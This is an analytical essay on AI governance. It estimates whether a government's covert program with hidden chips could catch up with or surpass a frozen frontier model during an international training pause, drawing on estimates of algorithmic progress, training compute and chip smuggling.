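# Catching up with or surpassing a frozen AI frontier using covert compute

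## What a pause freezes and what a covert program could aim for

A pause on frontier AI training is a temporary halt, agreed or imposed, to training AI models beyond a set limit. Some proposals call for a very long pause. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, describes a global moratorium that would last until the field has justified confidence that it can resume without catastrophe, which could take decades of research. In *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project offers as a recommendation, the US and Chinese governments delay the creation of superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Under such a pause, the most capable model that anyone lawfully trained before the halt is the last legal model, or the frozen frontier, and no legal project may exceed it while the pause lasts.

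Suppose the last legal model took 100,000 advanced chips about three months to train, and a government runs a covert program that goes on training with 10,000 hidden chips of the same kind, in breach of the pause. The program starts with a tenth of the compute it needs. But researchers keep finding ways to reach a given capability with fewer operations, so the same 10,000 chips can train a more capable model each year, while the capability the program has to match stays fixed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives an example in which the compute needed for a fixed capability falls threefold a year, so a model that took 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to train in 2022 would take only about 1,000 in 2024. At that rate, the program would close a tenfold shortfall in a little over two years. Surpassing the last legal model is a separate task, because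 nobody has yet shown how to do it.

### Compute, methods and effective compute

Developers train a model by adjusting its parameters, often billions of numbers, which takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. Analysts often count hardware in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100, about 10^15 FLOP per second at peak, though real training runs fall well short of peak. At an assumed 40% of peak, 100,000 H100e running for 100 days perform about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, and 10,000 H100e perform a tenth of that. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that training compute for the most notable models has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year since 2010.

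Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods and data that lowers the compute needed for a given capability. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from the research group Epoch AI, suggests that, despite the name, most of the gain may come from better training data and comparatively little from new algorithms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures the progress in two ways, as a fall in the compute needed for a fixed capability and as a rise in the capability available from a fixed compute budget. Both matter to a covert program, because the fall brings the frozen model's capability within reach and the rise might let the program surpass it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates of the yearly fall that range from threefold to sixtyfold.

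Researchers compare projects that use different methods by their effective compute, which is physical training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods relative to a base year. A run of 10^25 FLOP with methods four times as efficient as those of the base year has an effective compute of 4 × 10^25 FLOP. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses effective compute as its main measure of AI development.

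The multiplication assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one, but some methods save a larger proportion in larger runs. Epoch AI reports experiments in which the Transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. These runs are tiny by current standards, so extrapolations from them are uncertain. Still, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of its extrapolated efficiency gains (on a logarithmic scale) to two innovations of this kind. A covert program with a tenth of the leaders' compute may therefore gain less efficiency from a known method than the leaders did.

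### Catching up and surpassing as conditions

Let C be the compute, in FLOP, that a covert program can put into one final training run. Let A(t) be the efficiency of its methods t years into the pause, relative to the leaders' methods on the day the pause began. A(0) is 1 if the program starts level with the leaders and less than 1 if it starts behind them. Let E be the effective compute of the frozen model, measured relative to the best methods at the start of the pause. If the model's developer used those methods, E equals the physical compute that went into the model.

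Catching up means training or obtaining a model as capable as the frozen frontier. For a program that trains its own, the condition is:

C × A(t) ≥ E

Surpassing means producing a model clearly more capable than the frozen frontier. If that takes k times the effective compute, with k greater than 1, the condition is:

C × A(t) ≥ k × E

C is smaller than the hidden stock of chips would suggest, because a program that wants better methods has to test them, and chip-hours spent on experiments can't be used for the final run. C also depends on how long the final run lasts. And k is a multiple of effective compute, which does not translate directly into test scores. A model with 1.1 times the effective compute of another would be hard to tell apart from it.

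If efficiency grows by a constant factor g each year, then A(t) = g^t, and a program that starts with the same methods as the frontier catches up after ln(E/C) / ln(g) years. It surpasses the frontier by a factor of k after ln(kE/C) / ln(g) years. With a tenfold shortfall (E/C = 10), k = 10 and g = 3, the program catches up after 2.1 years and is ahead by a factor of 10 after 4.2 years.

But there is no good reason to expect g to be the same in both places. The catch-up rate is the factor by which the compute needed for an already achieved capability falls each year. The frontier rate is the factor by which new methods raise effective compute each year for a project with no better model to copy. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a post that MIRI published in December 2025, draws this distinction and gives reasons why catching up may be faster. Once a model has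 reached some level, others can train on its outputs (distillation). Its existence also shows later projects that the level is attainable and where to put their effort, and the methods behind it may leak. A project beyond the frontier has none of these advantages. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), which asks how developers with little compute might compete, concludes that they can overtake the leaders only by improving methods and data faster than the leaders do. Copying the leaders' innovations and training on their models' outputs mainly help a developer draw level. Finding new methods also takes compute, because researchers have to run experiments to develop and validate them, as *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out.

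As an illustration, if the catch-up rate is 10 and the frontier rate is 3, the program with a tenfold shortfall would now catch up after one year, but it would still need 4.2 years to surpass the frozen model by a factor of ten if it had to rely on the frontier rate throughout. The 4.2 years may be an overestimate, because a program that has copied the frozen model's training methods can keep using them to go further. A gain from training on the frozen model's answers, however, probably runs out near E. A new method that reduces the compute needed for a stronger model will usually also reduce the compute needed to match the frozen one, so the catch-up rate should seldom be lower than the frontier rate. MIRI's post raises one consideration that favours work at the frontier, which is that better methods matter more if extra compute brings sharply diminishing returns there.

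### Why leaders normally stay ahead, and what changes when they stop

Falling training costs do not normally let other developers overtake the leaders. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the standard explanation, using a two-step model. A sum of money i buys a compute budget b = f_h(i), which depends on the price of hardware. That budget then yields performance p = f_a(b), which depends on the quality of algorithms. Both functions improve with time, so the same sum buys more performance each year. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test set, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021.

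As a result, any fixed level of performance gets cheaper, so more actors can reach it (the access effect). Any fixed budget also buys higher performance, which benefits the largest spenders as much as anyone (the performance effect). Pilz and colleagues illustrate both effects with a large investor, a middling one and an individual, all waiting for the same new capability. The large investor gets it first and has moved on to something better by the time the middling investor reaches it. When the individual can finally afford it, both investors are well ahead. Capabilities spread, but the largest spenders tend to get new ones first, including dangerous ones.

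A freeze removes the performance effect for the legal leaders but leaves the access effect in place. Pilz and colleagues describe a natural version of this, in which performance has a ceiling, as in the recognition of handwritten digits. Leaders who have reached the ceiling gain nothing more from better methods, and smaller actors slowly catch up. A pause imposes a ceiling by law, which stops only those who obey it. A covert program that has caught up can therefore keep going, and it is then the only actor that still benefits from the performance effect.

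The table shows a covert program that starts with a tenth of the last legal model's training compute. The assumptions are that methods improve threefold a year for everyone who trains models, and that without a pause the leaders' training compute would keep growing 4.1-fold a year. The figures are effective compute, with the last legal model set at 1.

| Years into the pause | Covert program | Leaders, capability frozen | Leaders, only training compute capped | Leaders, no pause |
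|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 3 | 12 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 9 | 151 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 1 | 27 | about 1,900 |

Without a pause, the covert program's effective compute falls from 1/10 of the leaders' to about 1/700 in three years. If capability is frozen, the program passes the leaders early in the third year. An intermediate case is a limit on training compute alone. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that this would not pause AI development, because data and algorithms would keep improving. Legal developers at the cap would then keep their tenfold advantage over the covert program indefinitely, unless it got more chips or trained for longer. But the best legal model would keep getting more capable, which is what most advocates of a pause want to prevent.

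Evidence from ordinary competition only partly applies to a frozen frontier. Epoch AI doubts that developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute can make up the difference, partly because the leaders also benefit from shared innovations and advance further during the months a rival needs to train a copy. Neither reason applies when the frontier is frozen. Finding new methods with few chips is still difficult, however, which makes surpassing the frontier harder.

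The table's middle columns look too favourable to the covert program for two reasons. First, the program already owns its chips, so cheaper hardware doesn't help unless it can secretly obtain more. Of the two functions in the Pilz model, only f_a keeps improving for it. Second, the Pilz model takes better efficiency as given, but much of it has come from the developers whom a pause would stop. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes restricting research into AI algorithms as well as the size of training runs. And if *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* is right that growth in compute has driven much of the measured progress, then holding compute down would slow A(t) even where research stayed legal. A freeze therefore holds the frontier in place but may also slow the program trying to reach it. The size of that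 slowdown is uncertain and may differ between copying and discovery.

### Matching, leading and becoming dangerous

Three questions about a covert program have different answers: when it matches the frozen model, when it leads everyone else, and when it reaches a level that is dangerous in itself. People who worry about such programs often conflate them.

The date of matching depends only on C, A(t) and E, but whether the program leads depends on what everyone else has, which varies with the terms of the pause. *AI Breakout Time*, a forum post from September 2026, points out that a freeze could hold each company at its present level or let laggards draw level with the leader. Another covert program could also be further along. Pilz and colleagues observe that developers at a ceiling can still use their larger stock of chips to run more copies of their models, so a covert program with 10,000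 chips and a slightly better model could be weaker in practice than a legal industry with millions. Any lead might also be short, because legal developers who resume with many more chips could quickly overtake a program that is only slightly ahead. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a pause during which available compute keeps growing, which lets the halted developer catch up afterwards.

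A covert program could build a dangerous model before it matches the frozen frontier or long after it takes the lead, depending on D, the effective compute at which a model becomes dangerous. If D is below E, the frozen model is already dangerous, and a covert program reaches D before it matches the frontier. If D is well above E, a program can match the frozen model and lead the world for years without reaching D. The value of D depends on how danger is defined. Barnett's broad definition includes models that can cause catastrophic harm directly, models that can substantially help to build such systems, and models that someone could modify to do either. Under that definition, a model that only speeds up AI research can qualify, so D is much lower than it would be under a definition based on direct harm.

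*AI Breakout Time* proposes using the distance between E and D to set the permitted level of capability. A skilled and well-resourced team starting at that level should need an estimated two to three years to reach grave danger. The idea comes from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. The margin is wide because the estimate could be badly off and institutions need perhaps a year to react. The post also claims that progress speeds up because each model helps researchers build the next. If so, A(t) depends partly on the program's own progress. Once the program has matched the frozen model, it has a better model to help with the remaining research, so getting from E to D takes less time than the catch-up rate or the frontier rate before that point would suggest.

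The date of danger matters most for enforcement because reaching D is so hard to undo. Barnett notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but can run on only a few, and that other states may be unable to verify that every copy is gone. Inspectors who find the covert program a month before it reaches D can still shut down a training run, but once it has reached D they may have to search for files that fit on a single disk.

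## Measuring the gap between hidden chips and the last legal model

At the start of a pause, the size of a covert program's task depends mainly on the ratio E/C, where E is the effective compute of the frozen model and C is the compute the program can put into one training run. Neither number is public. E depends on which model an analyst treats as the last legal one, and any estimate of C relies on a guess about hidden chips.

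### Choosing the reference model

Outsiders can test the best model on sale, but using it as the baseline would usually understate the frontier, because companies hold better models internally. Delaney and Acharya (2025) point out in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that the leading models spend months in internal use before release, and that companies may never release some of their most important systems. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it already had another model that could reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which the public would not get for months.

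A few months make a large difference to E. Suppose the best unreleased model is half a year newer than the best released one. If training compute grows 4.1-fold a year and methods improve threefold a year, the newer model used about twice as much compute, about 1.7 times as efficiently. Its E is then about 3.5 times as large, and a covert program that had matched the released model would need roughly another 14 months of threefold annual progress to match the unreleased one. The true difference may be smaller, since an unreleased model sometimes shares most of its training with a released one and differs only in the final stages.

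The frozen frontier includes unreleased models, because a developer can lawfully train a model without selling it. An analyst who uses the best released model will therefore underestimate E and expect the covert program to catch up sooner than it would. The best released model is still the better reference for judging how far a program could get by copying, since outsiders can't collect answers from an unreleased model. Delaney and Acharya want the US government to require more transparency about companies' most capable internal systems. A pause would need a similar requirement so that its enforcers know how capable the frozen frontier is.

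A covert program could also be measured against the treaty's own limit. If a treaty capped training runs at 10^25 FLOP, a program with 10,000 H100e could break the cap in about a month, but its model would still be far behind one trained with 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP. The limit may also change. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes the plan in *AI 2040*, under which the United States and China later raise a shared ceiling on capabilities together, so a covert program's target would rise too.

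Governments could also advance the frontier just before they freeze it. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates that a national project could bring the growth of training compute forward by two years. At 4.1-fold growth per year, that is a factor of about 17. A pause after such a project would leave a covert program much further behind in compute, though the frozen model would also be more capable and so more dangerous to copy.

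### Converting chips into training compute

The compute available for a training run is the product of four quantities:

C = N × P × u × t

N is the number of chips in H100e, P is the peak speed of one H100, u is the share of that peak the run achieves, and t is its length in seconds. The figure of 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP for 100,000 H100e at 40% of peak follows from a run of 100 days, or 8.64 × 10^6 seconds:

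C = 10^5 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP

Each H100e contributes about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP in 100 days, so dividing a model's training compute by that number gives the number of chips needed to train it in the same time. As of September 2025, Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or about 145,000 H100e running for 100 days. That figure is plausible for xAI, whose Colossus system had 200,000 AI chips in March 2025, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*.

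Chip counts are easy to misread. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), estimates that China would have 4.6 million AI accelerators by the end of 2025, against 14.3 million in the United States. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had only about 2 million H100 equivalents (H100e) at that date. Much of the difference may come from the units, since many of the chips in China are weaker than an H100, but the two estimates may also disagree about the number of chips. The compute available from a given chip also depends on numerical precision. An H100 can perform about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and the usual peak figure of 10^15 operations per second is for 16-bit. A program that did most of its training in 8-bit arithmetic could therefore get up to twice the FLOP from the same chips.

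The 40% is an assumption about a well-run cluster. A covert program with chips spread over several sites and slow connections between them might get 20%, which would halve C.

It has more freedom over time. A company racing its rivals can't spend a year on one run, but a program chasing a frozen model can. It should not stretch the run indefinitely, though, because a run mostly commits it to the methods it had at the start, and it may do better to wait for improved ones. If chips supply R FLOP a year and methods improve by a factor g each year, a run of r years that begins after a wait of w years delivers effective compute of R × r × g^w. Setting this equal to E and minimising w + r gives the best length for the run:

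r = 1 / ln(g)

For g = 3, that is about 11 months. This length doesn't depend on the number of chips, provided the shortfall is large enough to make waiting worthwhile. A program with 10,000 H100e and a target of 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP would wait a year, train for 11 months and finish after 1.9 years. If it waited until a 100-day run was enough, it would finish after 2.4 years. Faster progress in methods favours shorter runs, and at g = 10 the best length is a little over five months. The comparisons below assume 100-day runs for both sides, so they somewhat understate what a covert program could do with a longer run.

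### How many chips might be hidden

The best-documented evidence on illicit chips concerns smuggling into China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s were smuggled there through the end of 2025 (median, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million). The median is about 3% of the world's AI compute at the time, and close to what xAI owned.

Epoch AI made the estimate in two ways. The first starts with chips diverted from legitimate supply chains. Indictments and press investigations describe diverted or missing chips totaling almost 300,000 H100e. Most of that total comes from the indictment of employees of the server maker Supermicro and press reports about Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Epoch AI discounts these figures because courts have not tested most of the allegations and some chips may never have reached China. It then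 scales the total up to account for undetected smuggling. Its central assumption, made partly by analogy with detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, is that about a quarter of diverted compute is detected. This gives a median of 530,000 H100e.

The other method multiplies the number of grey-market sellers inside China by the volume each one handles. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 sellers, each handling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports and gets a median estimate of 700,000 H100e.

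Epoch AI then averages random draws from the two distributions, which it acknowledges narrows the interval. The narrowing is justified only to the extent that the two methods' errors are independent, and the methods share some of the same cases. An analyst who needs a worst case should probably use the resale range alone, which extends to 2.3 million. Nearly all of the uncertainty is about how many diverted chips investigators have missed. Epoch AI says it can't tell from the evidence whether they have found 10% or 80%.

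None of this measures how many chips China could hide from a treaty. Smugglers have to deceive American officials, but reselling the chips is legal inside China, and many owners make little effort to conceal them. Reporters found dozens of sellers advertising openly. One $120 million order was so large that Nvidia sent staff to check that the equipment was installed properly. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. C4ADS treats these purchases as a sign of much more smuggling than the records show. But they also mean that inspectors with access to Chinese records, customers and data centres could find some of the smuggled chips quite easily.

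A government could also hide chips that weren't smuggled, by diverting domestic production or legal imports before it had to declare them. So 660,000 is neither an upper nor a lower limit on a hidden stock. Smuggled chips have an advantage for a covert program because the manufacturer's records don't show where they ended up, but the program would first have to gather them from many owners, some of whom bought only 200 or 300 at a time. CSIS argues that concentrated compute matters more than national totals in the contest between the two countries, and concentration also matters more than the total for a hidden stock.

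The AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, the verified slowdown at the centre of *AI 2040*, comes with an estimate of how much AI compute China could covertly acquire despite a treaty. It assumes that China starts diverting chips one year before a deal and that both sides are competent, China at diverting chips and the United States at carrying out the plan's countermeasures. As a reader quotes it in a discussion with one of its authors, the estimate is that China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The reader gives the median as 1.5 million H100e, and the author replies that this is before accounting for detection. The two statements probably refer to different stages, which would explain why they seem to conflict. A program might divert its chips without being caught and still be detected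 once it started running them.

In the scenario's covert-project branch, the project has only about 500,000 H100e. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, and about half of them go to AI research and development. That total roughly matches AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, which projects 100 million by December 2027 and growth of 2.25-fold a year, but the match is weak support because the same group produced both figures. At 200 million, the interval of 0.1% to 1.4% runs from 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e. The median of 1.5 million is 0.75% of the world total, while the project in the branch has 0.25%. The branch is therefore a fairly mild case by the authors' own estimate, and treating it as typical would understate the median stock by a factor of three.

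Secondary accounts of the plan add to the confusion by using different denominators. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project thinks it is possible to trace 98.5% of existing chips, which leaves 1.5% hidden. At one point the post applies that share to China's own chips. If China holds about a tenth of the world's compute, as Epoch AI's figures imply for 2025, then 1.5% of its chips is only 0.15% of the world's, or 300,000 H100e in 2029. A share of 1.5% of the world's chips would be 3 million. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, reports that in the scenario itself, each side becomes confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI compute. By his account, about 1% of compute sales have no traceable destination, and satellite images later lead inspectors to half of those chips. The remaining 0.5% would be about a million H100e, close to the median for a covert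 project, but the untraced chips belong to many owners around the world, and one government could not easily collect them all.

Epoch AI's estimate and the Plan A median differ by a little more than a factor of two in absolute terms, but by about a factor of four as shares of the world's compute. The smuggled chips were about 3% of the total in 2025, and the Plan A median is 0.75% in 2029. The lower share would make sense if the plan's enforcement worked much better than export controls have. If it worked no better and the share stayed at 3%, the hidden chips in 2029 would total 6 million H100e.

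### The same stock against a later frontier

Half a million H100e could train a model on the scale of Grok 4 in about a month. By 2029 the same stock might be a small fraction of what a single frontier run uses. How small depends on how fast training compute grows. If it keeps growing 4.1-fold a year from Grok 4, a frontier run at the start of 2029 would take about 7 × 10^28 FLOP. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* also finds that the performance of leading AI supercomputers has doubled every nine months, or about 2.5-fold a year. If training compute grows only at that rate, the 2029 run would take about 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP. Both figures are extrapolations from a single estimate of Grok 4's training compute.

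The table shows how much computation each stock could do in 100 days at 40% of peak. The last two columns show how many times larger the 2029 run would be.

| Hidden stock (H100e) | Source of the figure | FLOP in 100 days | Multiple of Grok 4 | Shortfall in 2029, 2.5-fold growth | Shortfall in 2029, 4.1-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 290,000 | Epoch AI, low end | 1.0 × 10^27 | 2 | 13 | 70 |
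| 500,000 | Plan A, covert branch | 1.7 × 10^27 | 3.5 | 7 | 40 |
| 660,000 | Epoch AI, median | 2.3 × 10^27 | 4.6 | 6 | 31 |
| 1,500,000 | Plan A, median | 5.2 × 10^27 | 10 | 2.4 | 13 |

The pattern is easier to see in shares of the world's compute. If a program hides a share h, and the last legal run used a share s for the same length of time, the program starts behind by a factor of s/h. Grok 4 needed about 1% of the world's compute in mid-2025, assuming a 100-day run, so a program with 0.5% would have been behind by a factor of two. The 2029 run would need about 2% under the slower growth rate and 10% under the faster one. A covert program therefore starts further behind if the leaders use a larger share of the world's compute for a single run, even when its own stock grows as fast as the world's.

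It seems unlikely that one developer would put a tenth of all AI chips into one run unless a government had merged the leading projects or runs had become much longer, so the last column looks too high for an ordinary commercial race. But one of the Plan A authors gives a similar ratio in a comment on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, saying that even a well-prepared covert project would have about 30 times less compute than the leading labs had before the deal. If the project has 500,000 H100e, each leading lab would have about 15 million, or 7% of the world's total. A lab would not use all of its chips for a final run, and a covert project would also need some for experiments. If both set aside similar shares, a factor of 30 is a reasonable estimate of the gap between their final runs. The Plan A authors think such a project would probably take more than a decade to become dangerous.

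The gap could be much smaller if the pause came sooner. Extending the Grok 4 estimate to October 2026 at the same two growth rates gives a frontier run of 1.6 × 10^27 to 2.9 × 10^27 FLOP. A program that controlled 660,000 H100e would start roughly level with the last legal model in compute. A government is unlikely to have all the chips smuggled into China ready in one hidden program, but with only a tenth of them, the program's compute would fall short by a factor of 7 to 13. That is no worse than the shortfall a much larger stock would face in 2029.

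All these ratios compare physical compute and assume the program starts with the leaders' methods. If its methods are half as efficient as theirs when the pause begins, every shortfall in the table doubles.

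## Estimating how fast the last legal model gets cheaper to reproduce

The catch-up rate determines how long a shortfall in compute delays a covert program. Barnett cites a range of estimates for how fast the compute requirement falls, from threefold to sixtyfold a year. A program with a thirtieth of the compute it needs would catch up in about three years at the slowest rate and in ten months at the fastest. The estimates at the two ends come from different periods, methods and definitions of progress, so taking a value in the middle means averaging unlike things.

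### From a list of models to a yearly factor

The most direct method needs three facts about each of many models: its release date, its score on some measure of capability, and an estimate of its training compute. The analyst picks a score and finds the first model that reached it. Moving forward in time, the analyst then keeps each later model that reached the same score with less compute than any model before it. The last step is to plot the compute of these record-setters against their release dates, on a logarithmic scale, and fit a straight line:

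log₁₀ F(t) = a − s × t

F is the least compute needed to reach the score, t is time in years, and s is the slope. F falls by a factor of 10^s each year. If s is 1, F falls tenfold each year, halving every 3.6 months.

MIRI's post *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* includes a check based on only two models. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. About seven and a half months later, the much smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B scored higher with about 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP of training. That is an elevenfold fall in training compute, equivalent to roughly 46-fold a year.

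However, two models are too few to establish a rate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives GPT-5 and Grok 4 as a cautionary example. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5^12, or more than 200 million, in a year. But the two companies had been using different methods all along, and their release dates happened to be close.

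The alternative is to fit a statistical model to many systems at once. In its simplest form, capability C depends on training compute F and on a term b for the quality of methods and data:

C = k × ln F + b

If b rises by Δb in a year, a developer can reach the same C with exp(Δb / k) times less compute. This approach uses more of the data, but the answer depends heavily on k, which measures how much capability a developer gains from extra compute alone.

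### What the estimates are

The threefold figure goes back to Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, who studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They looked only at pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Their starting point was a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's error L from its number of parameters N and the amount of text D it trains on:

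L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here E is the error that no amount of scaling removes, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues let each parameter and each unit of text count for more every year, at exponential rates estimated from the data. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the two rates combine into one for compute. They found that the compute needed for a fixed error halved about every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold reduction per year that is usually rounded to threefold.

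This estimate leaves out post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant or a reasoning model. It also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Epoch AI reports Parker Whitfill's criticism that this assumption could seriously bias the result, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* puts the possible correction at about a factor of ten over the whole period. That would lower the yearly figure to a little over twofold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of roughly twofold to sixfold, but takes it from a 2024 study whose data predate reasoning models.

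*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* covers more recent systems. It uses scores on 38 benchmarks to put 179 models on a single capability scale, then applies the equation with k and b. Its central values, k = 0.168 and Δb = 0.297 a year, give a fall of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about sixfold, a year. But k comes from only 12 models, four from each of three generations of Meta's Llama. The Llama 2 models alone give k = 0.20 and a fourfold fall, while the Llama 3.1 models give k = 0.12 and a twentyfold fall. When the paper instead estimates k from every model with a compute figure, the rate for models at the capability frontier drops to 2.7-fold. Its version of the direct method, which draws lines through record-setting models, gives a median of tenfold, and a simple regression gives twentyfold. The estimates therefore range from about threefold to twentyfold depending on the method, though the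 underlying data are largely the same.

MIRI's post applies the direct method to models from 2023 to 2025. It combines Epoch AI's compute estimates with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, then an average of ten benchmarks, and fits a separate line at every fifth point on the index. On the median line, the compute needed falls 16-fold a year. A weighted mean, with weights the author chose by judgement, falls 57-fold, which the title rounds up to 60. After considering other evidence, the author forecasts a 20-fold fall for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. That evidence includes the falling price of using models. One MIT analysis he cites attributes only about a threefold yearly fall in those prices to better algorithms, after allowing for competition and cheaper hardware.

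Work from 2026 adds evidence but does not narrow the range of estimates. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analyses 809 models that do not use extended reasoning, released between October 2022 and March 2025. It separates progress shared by all developers from the advantages of particular companies. Shared progress cut the compute needed for a given score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by a factor of 7.5 between the first and last parts of the period. That is about 3.5-fold a year over the 19 months between the midpoints of those parts. The estimate for the middle of the period is almost identical to the one for the end, so nearly all of the shared gain had come by the first half of 2024.

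They also tracked the smallest model that could pass a low fixed score. The compute it needed fell 50-fold among major developers and nearly 8,000-fold with smaller developers included. These drops took a little over two years at most, so the compute needed fell by a factor of at least 6 per year in the first case and at least about 60 in the second. The same data can support Barnett's low end or his high end, depending on whether an analyst tracks the typical developer or the lowest compute any developer needed.

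*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used about 7,000 model versions from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best score that developers could get from a given amount of pre-training compute. The limits fitted to earlier generations still held for later ones on four of six benchmarks, with errors below 2%, but the limit in mathematical reasoning kept rising. If the best score at a given compute has barely changed, the compute needed for a given score can't have fallen much either. Tests that models have nearly mastered would look equally stable, so this is only modest evidence that the compute needed has fallen slowly. The mathematics result suggests that a covert program might match the frozen model in mathematics long before it matched it in everything else.

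Epoch AI's essay on the subject gives its author's best guess as tenfold a year when all training is included, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold.

| Estimate | Evidence | Yearly fall in compute | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 231 models, 2012–2023, pre-training only | 2.7 | 1.8–5.3 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | k from 12 Llama models | 6 | 1–50 |
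| The same, direct method | ten bands of capability | 10 | 2–400 |
| The same, regression | models with compute estimates | 20 | 7–40 |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, median | 12 score levels, 2023–2025 | 16 | 2–30,000 |
| The same, weighted mean | nine of those levels | 57 | none given |
| The same, author's forecast | judgement | 20 | 2–200 |
| Mertens and colleagues, shared progress | 809 models, 2022–2025 | about 3.5 | none given |
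| Epoch AI, author's guess | judgement, including post-training | 10 | 2–50 |

Very different methods all point to rapid progress, and Epoch AI doubts that this is a coincidence. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the *Rosetta Stone* paper and MIRI's post both depend on Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. Companies rarely publish these numbers, and an error in Epoch AI's database would affect both results. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), which models whether AI research could become self-accelerating, finds that existing estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by an order of magnitude, more than for any other input to the model.

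### Do the high figures measure catching up?

Some of the steepest lines in MIRI's data start from a model that used an unusually large amount of compute. The first model at an index score of 45 is xAI's Grok 3. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out about a week later, in the same band, with far less estimated compute. The line for this level falls 30,000-fold a year, even though training did not become ten times as efficient in that week. Excluding this level lowers the weighted mean from 57 to about 25.

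A commenter on the post argued that Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B were the main cause of the results, because their developers had apparently used a great deal of compute to make up for less efficient methods. The author reran the analysis without the two models and got a weighted mean of 44 and an unchanged median of 16. The commenter then withdrew that claim. The median is still the safer figure, because a single erratic line barely affects it.

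The commenter's point is useful for analyzing a pause. If a developer trained a model wastefully, a competent rival can match it with much less compute, without waiting for better methods. A fitted line spreads this one-off saving over the whole period and makes it look like part of a yearly rate. An analyst should therefore ask how efficiently the last legal model was trained before applying any rate to it. If its developer used three times the compute that the best existing methods required, the covert program needs only a third of that compute from the start. Any further savings have to come from new methods.

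Errors in the compute data also tend to raise the estimate. The method keeps only the model with the lowest listed compute at each date, so a model whose compute is underestimated becomes a false record, while one whose compute is overestimated is usually excluded. Early versions of MIRI's analysis gave a rate of about 200 because of a couple of wrong entries, which the author later corrected. Missing data can also bias the estimate. OpenAI's o1 would probably have come before Grok 3 at the same capability level, but it has no reliable compute estimate. The commenter thought such gaps would more often make the measured rate too low.

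Test scores can also overstate progress. Later models have had more opportunity to absorb test questions from their training data (contamination), and their developers have had more time to tune them to popular tests. MIRI's author accepts both as important limitations. Epoch AI's essay also makes a small downward adjustment for tuning, on the grounds that some of the gains carry over to other tasks. The index gives weight to recent tests of tool use that nobody was training for in 2023, so old models look worse on it than they did on the tasks of their day. MIRI's author defends this choice for estimating the cost of matching today's models on next year's tasks. Under a freeze, the relevant cost is that of matching a fixed model on everything it can do, and a program that matched only its test scores might still fall well short.

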